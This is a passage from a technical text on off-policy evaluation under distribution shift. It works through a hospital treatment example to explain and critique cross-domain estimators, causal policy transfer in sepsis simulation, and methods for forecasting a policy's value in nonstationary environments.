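If hidden differences between the patients explain the drop in group B's recovery rate from 0.4 to 0.2, the drop just fits within $\Gamma=2$, because the share who would respond to the treatment has halved and the share who wouldn't has grown from 0.6 to 0.8, a factor of 1.33. The true value of 0.44 is above the guaranteed 0.24, so the guarantee holds, but it is loose enough that the hospital might turn down a useful treatment.

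In a simulated trial, Ek and Zachariah used 500 records to fit the selection model, another 500 to compute the limits, and 2,000 contexts from the target. In one target population, the usual logistic model of selection was badly wrong, while a more flexible tree-based model was close to the truth. Even with the flexible model, future losses exceeded the limit more often than promised, both at $\Gamma=1$ and with ordinary weighting. At $\Gamma=2$, losses exceeded the limit somewhat less often than the guarantee allowed.

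Nobody can observe $\Gamma$, so Ek and Zachariah use recorded variables to judge how large it might be. They leave one variable out of the selection model and take the resulting change in the odds as a guide to the effect of a hidden variable of similar strength. They tried this on 1,107 people from a US health survey, comparing blood mercury levels under high and low seafood consumption. Leaving out age, income or education changed the odds by a factor of less than 2. With $\Gamma$ as high as 2, they could still infer a 90% probability that a person with low consumption would stay below 8 micrograms per litre, a guidance limit for women of child-bearing age. Because they split the survey into a "trial" and a "target" themselves and simulated the outcomes with a fitted model, the exercise illustrates the procedure but is only a weak test of it.

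Weak overlap affects this method differently from ordinary weighting. If the trial covers only a small part of the target population, the weights become very large and the limit moves toward the highest possible loss, so the guarantee still holds but becomes less informative. The method also still needs a sample of contexts from the target. Without one, the analyst has to consider the worst case over a set of unobserved populations.

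## Borrowing data from related environments

The hospital has now sent 200 treatment records of its own, but its doctors have never given the new treatment. The policy "treat everyone" therefore always takes an action that is missing from these records. Weighting them gives an estimate of 0 for the policy's value, and a reward model fitted to them has no data on treated patients.

Other hospitals have the missing records. In addition to the clinic's 1,000 patients, there are 1,000 at a university hospital, half in each group, with treatment again decided by a coin flip. Suppose again that treated patients in group B recover at a rate of 0.4 at the clinic but 0.2 at the target hospital, so "treat everyone" is worth 0.44 at the target hospital. Patients at the university hospital respond as patients at the target hospital do.

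Natsubori and colleagues designed an estimator for such cases, where the target has new actions, a deterministic logging policy or very few records.

### Why simple pooling is biased

The obvious approach is to pool all the logs and give each record the policy weight from its own environment. The expected estimate is then the average of the policy's values in those environments, weighted by their numbers of records. "Treat everyone" has a value of 0.68 at the clinic and 0.50 at the university, so pooling their logs gives 0.59, far above the true value of 0.44.

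Leaving out the clinic lowers the estimate to 0.50. This is still too high because the university has fewer patients from group B than the target hospital, even though treated patients respond the same way at both. Natsubori and colleagues write that the bias disappears when the reward distributions match, but under their formula, a different mix of contexts can also cause bias.

### The cross-domain estimator

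Natsubori and colleagues start by grouping similar environments into clusters. They then split the expected reward in environment $k$ into two parts:

$$f_k(x,a)=g(x,a,C)+h_k(x,a).$$

The function $g$ is the part that all environments in cluster $C$ share, and $h_k$ is the part specific to environment $k$. If the environments are hospitals, $g$ could be a drug's usual effect at hospitals in the cluster, and $h_k$ could be how much better or worse the drug works at hospital $k$.

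To estimate the shared part, the analyst pools the logs of the target's cluster and reweights them to match the target. The weight is $\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_C(a\mid x)$, where

$$\pi_C(a\mid x)=\sum_{k\in C}\frac{n_k}{n_C}\,\frac{p_k(x)}{q(x)}\,\pi_k(a\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the logging policy in environment $k$, $n_k$ is its number of records, and $n_C$ is the total for the cluster. The ratio $p_k/q$ corrects for the mix of contexts, and Natsubori and colleagues fit it with the least-squares method described earlier. A record's weight depends on its context and action but not on which environment it came from.

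A reward model $\hat f_Q$ for the target is meant to capture the specific part. The full estimator is

$$\hat V=\frac1{n_C}\sum_{k\in C}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_C(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(y_i-\hat f_Q(x_i,a_i)\big)+\frac1{n_Q}\sum_{j=1}^{n_Q}\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_j)\,\hat f_Q(x_j,a),$$

where $i$ runs over the records of environment $k$, and $j$ over those of the target.

Suppose the cluster contains the target hospital and the university, with 1,200 records in all. Each treated patient gets weight 1.92 in group A and 2.88 in group B. The university saw 200 recoveries among treated patients in group A and 50 in group B. Without a reward model, the estimate is $(200\times1.92+50\times2.88)/1200=0.44$, which is correct.

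This estimator needs common cluster support instead of ordinary overlap. Every combination of context and action that can occur under the evaluated policy must have had a chance of occurring in at least one environment in the cluster. Natsubori and colleagues give the example of a film service that wants to recommend a film on mobile phones for the first time. Only its television log includes that film, so the method can evaluate the recommendation only if televisions are in the same cluster as phones.

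### Where the remaining bias comes from

Suppose the analyst also adds the clinic to the cluster. The weights still give each patient group its correct share, but the 400 treated patients in group B now come from two places with different recovery rates. At the clinic 60 of 150 recovered, and at the university 50 of 250, so the combined recovery rate is 0.275. The estimate rises to $0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.275=0.485$.

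A reward model could correct this. With $\hat f_k$ as the model for environment $k$, the bias formula of Natsubori and colleagues is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{k\in C}\eta_k\,(f_k-\hat f_k)-(f_Q-\hat f_Q)\Big],$$

where $\eta_k$ is environment $k$'s expected share of the cluster's records with that context and action. In words, the bias is the model's average error across the cluster minus its error in the target. The model doesn't need to predict the level of rewards correctly, only the differences between the target and the other environments. If it predicts 0.5 for treated group B patients at the clinic and 0.3 at the other two sites, every prediction is 0.1 too high, but the errors cancel and the estimate returns to 0.44.

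That correction requires separate predictions for each environment, but the published estimator subtracts the target's prediction from every record. With correct weights, these predictions cancel on average, so the estimate stays at 0.485 however good the model is. An analyst who expects rewards to differ within the cluster should subtract each environment's own prediction instead.

If a treatment is new to a hospital, the hospital's log contains no treated patients, so the analyst can't use it to estimate how their recovery rate there differs from the rate elsewhere. The analyst has to make an assumption about the difference, for example that it is the same as for untreated patients.

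A smaller cluster reduces this bias but leaves fewer records, which usually increases the variance. If the target is alone in its cluster, the method becomes the standard doubly robust estimator and again needs ordinary overlap.

### Tests on video recommendations

Natsubori and colleagues tested the method on KuaiRec, a dataset from a video-sharing app in which 1,411 users watched nearly all of 3,327 videos. Because the data are almost complete, the true value of any policy is known. They used 30 of the videos as actions and the fraction of each video watched as the expected reward, to which they added noise with a standard deviation of 1. They created ten environments, each with 100 records and its own mix of users and logging policy. The target's cluster consisted of the target and the three environments whose average logged rewards were closest to its own.

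The comparison included IPW, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator, each applied to the target's log alone and to all ten logs. With only one target record per action, the direct method on the target's log was the best of these, but its mean squared error was 6.79 times that of the cross-domain estimator. The best competitor changed with the size of the target log, while the cross-domain estimator was generally the most accurate at every size.

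The next table shows how mean squared error changes as the share of new actions in the target grows. In this version, the mix of users in each environment depended on randomly weighted user features.

| Estimator | No new actions | 20% new | 40% new | 60% new | 80% new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.81 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Doubly robust, target log | 4.33 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 2.95 | 3.80 |
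| Doubly robust, all logs | 2.76 | 2.24 | 3.54 | 3.32 | 1.45 |
| IPW, target log | 5.64 | 4.98 | 3.68 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| IPW, all logs | 2.18 | 2.25 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 2.94 |

The cross-domain estimator has the lowest error in every column, and new actions hardly affect it. New actions increase the bias of the target-only methods but also reduce their variance, because fewer actions remain in the log, so the errors of these methods don't rise steadily. As the number of users with a deterministic logging policy increased from 200 to 1,000, the error of target-only IPW rose from 3.20 to 7.00, while the cross-domain estimator's error fell slightly, from 1.32 to 1.22.

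These are large relative improvements, but a mean squared error of 1.1 is still a typical error of about 1, as large as the noise in a single reward. The table also leaves out the direct method, which was the strongest competitor in the small-sample test.

A more serious limitation is that all ten environments shared the same reward function. The experiment therefore tested the corrections for context and logging policy, but not how well the method estimates an environment-specific part of the reward. The shared reward function may also explain why the method beat its competitors even with all ten environments in one cluster.

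A separate synthetic test with 30 environments, nine of them in the target's cluster, did include specific effects. With 50 target records, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator, both applied to the target log, had 2.46 and 3.29 times the error of the cross-domain estimator. This is better evidence that borrowing can help when rewards differ, though the experimenters had assigned the clusters themselves.

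### Carrying a causal model from one hospital to another

Killian, Ghassemi and Joshi (2020), in *Counterfactually Guided Policy Transfer in Clinical Settings*, borrow a model of how patients' conditions change under treatment. They aim to learn a good policy for a new hospital rather than evaluate a given policy, but their method relies on a similar assumption about what carries over.

This approach assumes both hospitals have the same causal structure. A patient's condition and treatment determine the probabilities of the next condition, and patients of the same type respond the same way at either hospital. Only the proportions of patient types differ, and the records may not show a patient's type.

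One causal model scores each possible next condition by adding random noise to the logarithm of its probability, and the condition with the highest score occurs. From a patient's recorded outcome, one can infer which noise values could have produced it. Keeping those values and changing the treatment gives an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The model lets a new treatment change an outcome from $i$ to $j$ only if it multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. Data can't confirm this rule, because several causal models can fit the same records and still imply different outcomes under the new treatment.

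When the method infers the noise, it sometimes uses the source hospital's transition probabilities instead of the target's (20% of the time in the comparison below). It then uses the resulting hypothetical patient histories to refine the target's estimates. The method also penalizes the new policy for departing from the policy learned at the source.

Killian and colleagues tested this on a sepsis simulator, which *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (2026) describes as widely used for counterfactual off-policy evaluation. The simulator tracks heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose while a policy chooses among antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. The reward is 1 for discharge and −1 for death. The source had 10,000 patient histories, 10% of them from diabetics, who are harder to treat. The target had 2,000 histories, and the learning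 methods were not given patients' diabetes status.

The table shows the results when 80% of the target's patients were diabetic. The estimated values come from self-normalized weighting of whole patient histories.

| How the policy was learned | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Target records only | −0.74 | 0.64 |
| Source and target records pooled | −0.48 | 0.98 |
| Source policy, unchanged | −0.39 | 0.59 |
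| Target records, kept close to source policy | −0.34 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus hypothetical histories | −0.21 | 0.77 |
| Full method, with source transitions | −0.15 | 0.73 |

Transfer clearly helped, and most of the gain came from staying close to the source policy. Using the source's transition probabilities added only the last 0.06. Pooling did worse than the unchanged source policy, perhaps because only about 22% of the pooled patients were diabetic. A policy that imitated the target's logged decisions also scored −0.21, close to the full method's score.

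All six policies had negative true values, but their off-policy estimates were all well above zero. The estimates also ranked the pooled policy first when it was second to last, so a hospital relying on them would have chosen a poor policy.

The benefit of transfer also depended on the amount of target data. With 500 target histories, transfer did not reliably beat learning from the target data alone. It had a clear advantage with more histories, but that advantage shrank once there were enough to learn a good policy without transfer.

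Killian and colleagues chose the method's settings by checking each policy's true performance in the target, which a real hospital couldn't do. The simulator also used the same disease mechanism in both hospitals, so the experiment shows what happens when the patient mix changes but not when the mechanism does.

### When the environments are less similar than assumed

If the clinic in the earlier example had 10,000 records instead of 1,000, most of the treated group B patients in the cluster would come from that clinic. Their combined recovery rate would rise from 0.275 to 0.371, and the estimate would rise from 0.485 to 0.543. Adding data from the wrong source makes the estimate less accurate, even though the larger sample makes it look more precise.

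Average logged rewards are a weak guide to which environments belong together. A hospital with healthy patients and poor treatment can have the same average recovery rate as one with very sick patients and excellent treatment. The average also contains no information about actions the target has never tried. Neither test by Natsubori and colleagues put the target in a cluster with a different shared reward, so they don't show how harmful this mistake can be.

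The same problem can affect a causal model. If bacteria at the new hospital resist the usual antibiotics, the source's transition probabilities will overstate how well those drugs work, and the penalty for departing from the source policy will also favour them.

### Whether a small target sample can reveal the problem

A small pilot can reveal a gap as large as the one between the clinic's rate and the hospital's, but smaller gaps are much harder to detect. When the cluster includes both the clinic and the university, the borrowed rate is 0.275, only 0.075 above the true rate. If the hospital treats 20 patients from group B as a pilot, that gap is smaller than one standard error. The hospital would need about 170 treated patients for the gap to equal two standard errors.

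Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, explain why a source's bias is so difficult to measure. The natural estimate of the bias is the difference between the source's estimate and the target's. If the samples are independent, the variance of this difference is the sum of the two variances, so measuring the bias is at least as hard as estimating the target's value directly.

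Borrowing can still help when the source is somewhat biased. The 20-patient pilot has a typical error of 0.089, compared with 0.078 for the borrowed rate, including its bias. The best weighted average of the two would have an error of about 0.059, but finding the right weights requires knowing the bias. Oberst and colleagues show that no way of combining the estimates beats the target sample alone for every possible bias. They recommend calculating the bias threshold, the largest bias at which borrowing still helps, and asking whether the real bias could plausibly exceed it.

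Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Experimental and Historical Data for Policy Evaluation*, reach a related conclusion for companies that supplement a short experiment with older records. Their basic method uses the estimated bias to choose how much weight to give each data source. It works well when the reward shift is very small, because borrowing does little harm, and when the shift is large, because it is easy to detect. Moderate shifts are the most harmful because they are hard to detect but large enough to cause substantial error. For these, Li and colleagues recommend choosing the weights to minimize a pessimistic estimate of the error.

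All these checks need target data on the action in question. Without a pilot, the hospital can only compare untreated patients across sites. If untreated patients in group B recover at the same rate everywhere, the clinic and the university look equally suitable as sources, even though the treatment works twice as often at the clinic.

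## Forecasting a policy's value when the environment changes over time

The clinic's owners now ask what "treat everyone" will achieve next year. When the target was another hospital, somebody could send a patient register or run a small pilot, but next year's patients haven't arrived. $V_t(\pi)$ denotes the policy's value at time $t$, and $t'$ is the future date of interest. The log has no records from $t'$, so treating the date as another context feature and reweighting as before would put a zero in the density ratio's denominator. Shimizu and colleagues give this as a reason why reweighting to an observed target population can't be used for forecasting.

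The analyst therefore has to assume something about how the past relates to the future. If website visitors' preferences changed completely at every visit, logged visits would not help predict the next one.

### Why recent data estimate the present

A common response to change is to give recent records more weight than old ones. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019), in *When People Change their Mind*, analyse two ways of doing this with IPW. A sliding window averages the weighted rewards of only the latest $\tau$ records. Exponential discounting keeps all the records but multiplies each one's weight by a factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, for every step since it was recorded.

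Jagerman and colleagues assume that the policy's value changes by at most $k$ from one record to the next. The bias of ordinary IPW can then be as large as $k(t-1)/2$ after $t$ records, so it may grow as the log gets longer. With a window of $\tau$ records, the bias is at most $k(\tau-1)/2$ and the variance is $\sigma^2/\tau$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single weighted reward. A short window has little bias but high variance, so they choose the length that minimizes the estimated mean squared error.

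Suppose the clinic saw 1,000 patients a year for three years, still deciding whom to treat by coin flip, and the value of "treat everyone" was 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56 in successive years. A fall of 0.02 a year is 0.00002 per patient, and $\sigma^2$ is about 0.8. Under these formulas, the best window covers about 1,600 patients.

That window is best for estimating the value today. If the target lies $h$ records ahead, the bias can be as large as $k\big((\tau-1)/2+h\big)$, and shortening the window doesn't reduce the $kh$ part. Discounting has the same problem. Both methods average past values with nonnegative weights, so if the accurate yearly values are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56, the estimate must lie between 0.56 and 0.60. If the decline continues, next year's value will be 0.54, which no choice of window or discount rate can produce.

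### Extrapolating a trend

*Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, 2017) treats the problem as time-series forecasting. The analyst uses off-policy evaluation to estimate what the evaluated policy would have achieved in each past period, then applies any forecasting method to this series of estimates to predict its next value.

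The need for this was apparent in three years of data from a company's website. Orders per visit differed clearly between the first 500 days and the next 500, even though the evaluated policy was the same as the logging policy, so no error in the policy weights could explain the difference.

Thomas and colleagues made the forecasts with ARIMA, a standard family of models that removes trends from a series by taking differences, then predicts it from its recent values and recent errors. They compared ARIMA with the average of all past estimates, using a simulated car whose engine weakens over time and marketing data from three companies. The table shows root mean squared errors.

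| Data | Amount of change | ARIMA forecast | Average of the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | Large | 17.2 | 68.2 |
| Marketing, company 1 | Large | 0.00334 | 0.00681 |
| Marketing, company 2 | Mild | 0.000248 | 0.000290 |
| Marketing, company 3 | Little | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Forecasting helped most where the environment changed most, and did no harm where it hardly changed. But the average of the entire past is a weak baseline when there is a trend, and the comparison didn't include a sliding window. The forecasts also covered only one step ahead, so they don't show how well forecasting works several months ahead. The true values were unknown, so the errors measure the distance to the next off-policy estimate, which is itself noisy.

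Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, use a simpler forecast in a method called Prognosticator. It fits a curve to the past estimates by least squares and reads off the curve at a future period. With estimates $\hat V_1,\dots,\hat V_K$, the forecast for $\delta$ periods ahead is

$$\hat V_{K+\delta}=\psi(K+\delta)^\top(\Psi^\top\Psi)^{-1}\Psi^\top\,(\hat V_1,\dots,\hat V_K)^\top .$$

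Here $\psi(k)$ is a list of functions of the period number $k$, and $\Psi$ stacks these lists for the past periods. The list $(1,k)$ gives a straight line, and sines and cosines allow more complicated curves.

For the clinic, a straight line fitted to 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56 gives a forecast of 0.54 for the fourth year. This forecast is a weighted sum of the three estimates, with weights $-\tfrac23$, $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac43$. The negative weight on the first year lets the forecast fall below every past value. It also means that, for the same recent record, a policy that did worse early on gets a higher forecast, because it has been improving.

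Prognosticator assumes that outside causes drive the change and that every policy's value moves smoothly. Shimizu and colleagues describe it as a method for abrupt change because it splits the log into periods and treats each one separately. But a curve fitted across the periods forecasts well only if the values follow a smooth pattern.

One can also forecast the environment itself. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes that a set of parameters captures everything that changes, and that the system gets a noisy measurement of them after each episode. Its method predicts the next parameters from recent measurements, then looks for a good policy in the predicted environment. This could suit a clinic where only the share of drug-resistant infections changes and a laboratory measures it every month.

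### Noise and wrong trends

Each yearly IPW estimate at the clinic has a standard error of about 0.029. Extrapolation raises the standard error to about 0.044 for the forecast of 0.54, giving a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.63. The interval includes 0.60, so three years of data aren't enough to establish that the policy is getting worse.

If the environment hasn't changed, extrapolating is less precise than averaging all the data. Chandak and colleagues prove that the least-squares forecast is still unbiased in a stationary environment, and they see little reason not to use the method if the environment might be changing. But with three equal periods, the forecast's standard error is about 2.6 times that of the pooled average.

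Shorter periods make each estimate noisier. A month at the clinic has about 83 patients, which raises the standard error to about 0.10. If the analyst fits a straight line, most of this extra noise averages out because there are also more points. The noise is much more harmful to a model that predicts each value from the previous one. Noise in the previous value biases the estimated coefficient toward zero, and adding more months doesn't remove this bias. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.03, a simple regression of each estimate on the previous one recovers about half of the true coefficient from yearly estimates and only about 8% from monthly ones.

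Prognosticator has a weighted version that reduces noise from the policy weights. It minimizes

$$\sum_i \rho_i\big(G_i-c^\top\psi(i)\big)^2,$$

where $G_i$ is the total reward logged in episode $i$, $\rho_i$ is the policy weight for the whole episode, and $c$ contains the curve's coefficients. An episode that the evaluated policy would almost never produce then has little influence on the curve. In the unweighted version, such an episode would enter as an estimate near zero and could drag the curve down. The weighted version is slightly biased, but the bias disappears in large samples if the environment is stationary.

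Chandak and colleagues used both versions to learn policies in three simulations (a recommender with seasonal tastes, a moving goal, and insulin dosing for diabetes). As the environments changed faster, two methods without a forecast got worse quickly, while Prognosticator held up better. Only the weighted version did well in the diabetes simulation, because the policy weights were very noisy. The researchers tried 2,000 combinations of settings for each method in each simulation and reported the best, which a company with a single log couldn't do.

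More data won't help if the assumed trend has the wrong shape. If the clinic's decline is over and the value stays at 0.56, the straight-line forecast will be 0.02 too low for next year and 0.10 too low for the fifth year. A more flexible curve can fit the past better and still forecast poorly, because many curves that give the same values for the past three years give different values for the next one.

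### Matching dates that share a feature

Many changes repeat. People listen to different music at weekends, and shops sell more before holidays. Shimizu and colleagues use these patterns without fitting a curve through time. The analyst picks a time feature $\phi(t)$, such as the day of the week or the season, and gives extra weight to past records whose feature matches that of the target date.

Their estimator starts by splitting the average reward into two parts:

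$$f_t(x,a)=g(x,\phi(t),a)+h_t(x,a).$$

The function $g$ contains whatever depends on the time feature, and $h_t$ contains everything else that changes over time. This split is always possible, so it isn't an assumption. The estimate for date $t'$ is

$$\hat V_{t'}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\{\frac{\mathbb 1[\phi(t_i)=\phi(t')]}{p(\phi(t'))}\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i,t')}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i,t_i)}\big(y_i-\hat f_{t_i}(x_i,a_i)\big)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i,t')\,\hat f_{t'}(x_i,a)\Big\}.$$

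This is the doubly robust estimator with one more weight. The indicator $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for matching dates and 0 otherwise, and $p(\phi(t'))$ is the share of the log that matches.

Suppose a music service has 700 records, 100 for each day of the week. A coin flip decided which of two playlists each listener got, and the service wants to know how often listeners would finish playlist A if everybody got it. The finishing rate for A is 0.6 on weekdays and 0.4 at weekends. In the log, 150 of the 250 weekday listeners who got A finished it, as did 40 of the 100 weekend listeners who got it. Ordinary IPW gives $(150+40)\times2/700=0.543$, which is the average over the week.

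For next Saturday, the analyst uses "weekday or weekend" as the time feature. Weekend records make up $2/7$ of the log, so each gets an extra weight of 3.5, and weekday records get 0. Without a reward model, the estimate is $40\times2\times3.5/700=0.4$, which is correct. But only 200 of the 700 records contribute, and the standard error rises from about 0.034 to about 0.061.

Besides ordinary overlap, the method needs a log that includes some dates with the same time features as the target date. For example, an analyst can't use the month as a feature to forecast December from a log that covers only June to August.

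The formula also assumes that the mix of contexts stays the same, because its reward-model part averages over all logged contexts. If the service has different listeners at weekends, that part should average over only weekend listeners when forecasting for a weekend. Shimizu and colleagues extend the formula to do this, assuming that the mix stays the same across matching dates, such as weekends.

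### What the time feature misses

When the log meets both conditions, the bias is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\mathbb 1[\phi(t)=\phi(t')]}{p(\phi(t'))}\Big(\big(f_t-f_{t'}\big)-\big(\hat f_t-\hat f_{t'}\big)\Big)\Big],$$

averaged over logged dates and contexts and over the evaluated policy's actions. As with the cross-domain estimator, the reward model only has to get differences right, here those between matching past dates and the target date.

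That is still difficult if there is a trend. Suppose listeners finished playlist A on 44% of weekends in the first half of the log and 40% in the second half, and the rate will be 36% on the target Saturday. Matching alone gives the past weekend average of 42%. A reward model that has learned both past levels but predicts 40% for every later date lowers the estimate to 40%, which is still 4 percentage points too high. Random forests, which Shimizu and colleagues use in their simulations, extrapolate over time in this way. Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't accurately estimate the leftover change at a future date without data from that date or strong assumptions.

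A finer time feature reduces the bias only if it makes the matching dates more similar to the target. Shimizu and colleagues argue that it reduces the bias by making matches rarer, but the weight $1/p(\phi(t'))$ grows by the same factor, which cancels the effect. Matching on the exact day of the year would remove seasonal differences, but every match would still come from an earlier year, before the latest part of any long-term trend.

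To choose the feature, they list candidates such as season, month, day of the week, holidays and combinations of these. They then pick the one with the smallest sum of squared bias and variance. Since the true bias is unknown, they estimate it by how far a candidate's estimate is from that of the finest feature on the list. For the music service, the calculation looks like this:

| Time feature | Estimate for Saturday | Squared estimated bias | Variance | Sum |
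|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.543 | 0.0204 | 0.0011 | 0.0215 |
| Weekday or weekend | 0.400 | 0 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| Day of the week | 0.400 | 0 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |

The procedure picks "weekday or weekend", because separating Saturdays from Sundays halves the data without changing the estimate. In a real log, random error would also affect the estimated bias. The procedure can't detect an error that all the candidates share. If listeners have been losing interest in playlist A for months, every feature on this list, including the finest, gives an estimate that is too high.

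### Evidence for time features

Shimizu and colleagues simulated a year of logged data and evaluated a policy over the following year. Rewards depended on eight repeating seasons and on other changes over time, and the basic setting had 1,000 records and ten actions. Their estimator's estimates rose and fell with the policy's true value across the second year. Prognosticator's estimates were sometimes far off, for example in the first two seasons. Ordinary IPW and the doubly robust estimator had the largest bias, and this held for logs of 500 to 4,000 records.

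The advantage depended on how much of the reward the seasons explained, and all the methods did about equally well when that share was at most 20% of the reward function. The bias fell as the analyst divided the year into more seasons, but stopped falling after eight. Choosing the feature from the data worked almost as well as knowing the true one. The conditions were favourable because the simulated seasons had the same effects in both years.

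The test on real data used the KuaiRec video logs and measured how good the learned policies were, not how accurate the value estimates were. The methods learned from data from 5 July to 4 August 2020 and were tested on data from the following month. The reward was the fraction of a video that a user watched, which can exceed 1 if the user replays it.

| Learning method | Mean value in the next month | Standard deviation over 10 runs |
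|---|---|---|
| Time feature chosen from the data | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| Day of the week | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| Reward model | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Prognosticator | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| IPW | 1.02 | 0.70 |

The two versions with time features have the highest means, but the runs varied a lot. If the runs were independent, the lead of 0.19 over the plain reward model is less than one standard error. The values are also averages of three off-policy estimates on the test month, not directly observed outcomes. One month of data contains only four or five of each weekday, so the test provides little evidence about seasons or holidays.

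### Reusing old data to estimate the current value

A forecast starts from estimates of the present, so improving those estimates can also improve the forecast. Suppose the clinic's treatment has just lost half its effect, so treated patients now recover at a rate of 0.4 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The clinic has 100 new records and thousands of old ones. Pooling them would bias the estimate toward the old rates, but using only the new records would make it noisy.

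*Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (Liu, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) uses the old data only to build a reward model $\hat f_{\text{old}}$ and corrects the model's errors with new records, an idea taken from survey sampling. A doubly robust estimator that does this is unbiased even if the old model is badly out of date, as long as the logging probabilities are known. But a poor model leaves large errors to correct, which makes the estimate noisy.

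Their regression-assisted estimator therefore adjusts the old model first. It fits

$$\tilde f(x,a)=\beta_1+\beta_2\,\hat f_{\text{old}}(x,a)$$

to the new records, using the policy weights, and puts $\tilde f$ in place of the old model. At the clinic, the fit would be close to $\beta_1=0$ and $\beta_2=0.5$, because all the recovery rates have halved. If the patient mix is known, the standard error is about 0.075 with the unadjusted old model, the same as for IPW on the new records alone. The adjustment lowers it to about 0.066.

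Self-normalized weighting is the special case with only the constant $\beta_1$, and it already gives about 0.067 here. The old model helps little because it can only explain differences between the two groups, and most of the noise comes from who happens to recover within each group. Old data help more when contexts explain more of the reward.

Fitting the adjustment and computing the estimate on the same records introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, fast enough for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid in large samples. Liu and colleagues assume that the environment stays constant within each time interval and that the analyst knows when it changes. The estimator also requires some new records from the current time interval, so it can't directly estimate a policy's value in a future one.

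Liu and colleagues tested the method on a YouTube dataset with simulated changes and on film ratings by about 2,000 MovieLens users, divided into 24 periods of 60 days. Its 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and they were narrower than those of any other method that achieved this. Intervals from sliding windows did not achieve it. On MovieLens, adding even one earlier period to the window introduced enough bias to make the intervals invalid.

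Liu and colleagues then fitted a curve through each method's past estimates to predict the policy's value in the next interval. The regression-assisted estimator gave the best forecasts except on MovieLens with small samples. Some sliding-window methods estimated the current value well but forecast badly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the forecasting step can average out noise in the past estimates, but not their bias. An analyst who plans to extrapolate should therefore avoid heavy smoothing beforehand, because it makes each estimate lag behind the trend.

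### When the policy causes the change

The methods above assume the change would happen under any policy. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward of 8 for doing a daily task by walking, or 10 for doing it by running. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the next day's reward for both walking and running. If each day of running cuts later rewards by 1%, a robot that always runs starts earning less per day on day 24 than one that always walks, and its total reward falls behind on day 48.

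Trend regression gives a wrong forecast here because the logging policy caused the trend in the data. If the robot mostly ran during data collection, wear from running lowers the estimated value of walking from day to day. Extrapolating that trend would predict a further decline under a policy of walking, even though walking causes no wear.

Besides assuming that the way things change is fixed, Chandak and colleagues assume that a policy's current value contains enough information to predict its next value once we know which policy is running. (An extension uses several past values.) Under these assumptions, their method, called OPEN, applies policy weights twice:

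$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[V_{i+1}(\pi)\mid V_i(\pi)\big]=\mathbb E_{\text{log}}\big[\rho_i\,\hat V_{i+1}(\pi)\big].$$

The estimate $\hat V_{i+1}(\pi)$ already corrects for the actions taken in period $i+1$. The extra weight $\rho_i$ corrects for the actions in period $i$, which affected the environment at the start of period $i+1$. For the robot, this weight gives more influence to days that followed a day of walking.

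The method then has to learn how each period's value depends on the previous one from noisy estimates of both, and noise in the earlier estimate again biases the learned relationship toward zero. OPEN first predicts each period's value from the previous period's estimate, then uses this smoother prediction in place of the noisy estimate when learning how values change. This works because the previous period's estimate is related to the current value but uncorrelated with the noise in the current estimate. If both steps use linear models, the learned relationship converges to the true one.

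However, the double weighting requires a lot of data. If each period has ten decisions made by coin flip and the evaluated policy is deterministic, a period matches that policy with a probability of 1 in 1,024, and two consecutive periods both match with a probability of less than one in a million. OPEN normalizes its weights to limit the noise, but normalization can't make up for matching periods missing from the log.

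Chandak and colleagues compared OPEN with Prognosticator and with weighting methods on the robot, a car that wears out, air ambulances in a conflict zone, and insulin dosing. OPEN usually predicted future values better, including in the insulin simulation, where the policy didn't cause any of the change. They attribute the insulin result to Prognosticator's sensitivity to the choice of curve. When the environments changed very fast, OPEN's estimates sometimes became so noisy that its overall error was also high.

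### Breaks without precedent

Suppose a drug-resistant infection reaches the clinic after the log ends, and the value of "treat everyone" drops to 0.30. The latest year's data give an estimate of 0.56. The straight-line forecast is 0.54, and its 95% interval, from 0.45 to 0.63, excludes the true value. The interval accounts for random error around the assumed trend but not for the possibility that the trend ends. Matching on seasons would also fail, since no earlier winter had the infection. OPEN would fail if the infection altered how treatment affects later health, because the rule estimated from the log would no longer hold.

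The regression-assisted estimator can recover if someone notices the break and starts a new interval, but only once the clinic has enough records from after the break. Until then, it has the same problem as the other estimators.

A break inside the log can also distort later forecasts. Suppose the yearly values were 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50 because of a single drop, and the value then stays at 0.50. A straight line fitted to those three values predicts 0.47 for the next year, because it extends the one-time drop into a continuing decline. An analyst who knows the cause can restart the series after the break, but then has very few periods from which to learn a new trend. An analyst who trusts no pattern can instead assume a limit on how far the environment might move and evaluate the policy in the worst case within that limit.

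## Worst-case value when only the size of the shift is limited

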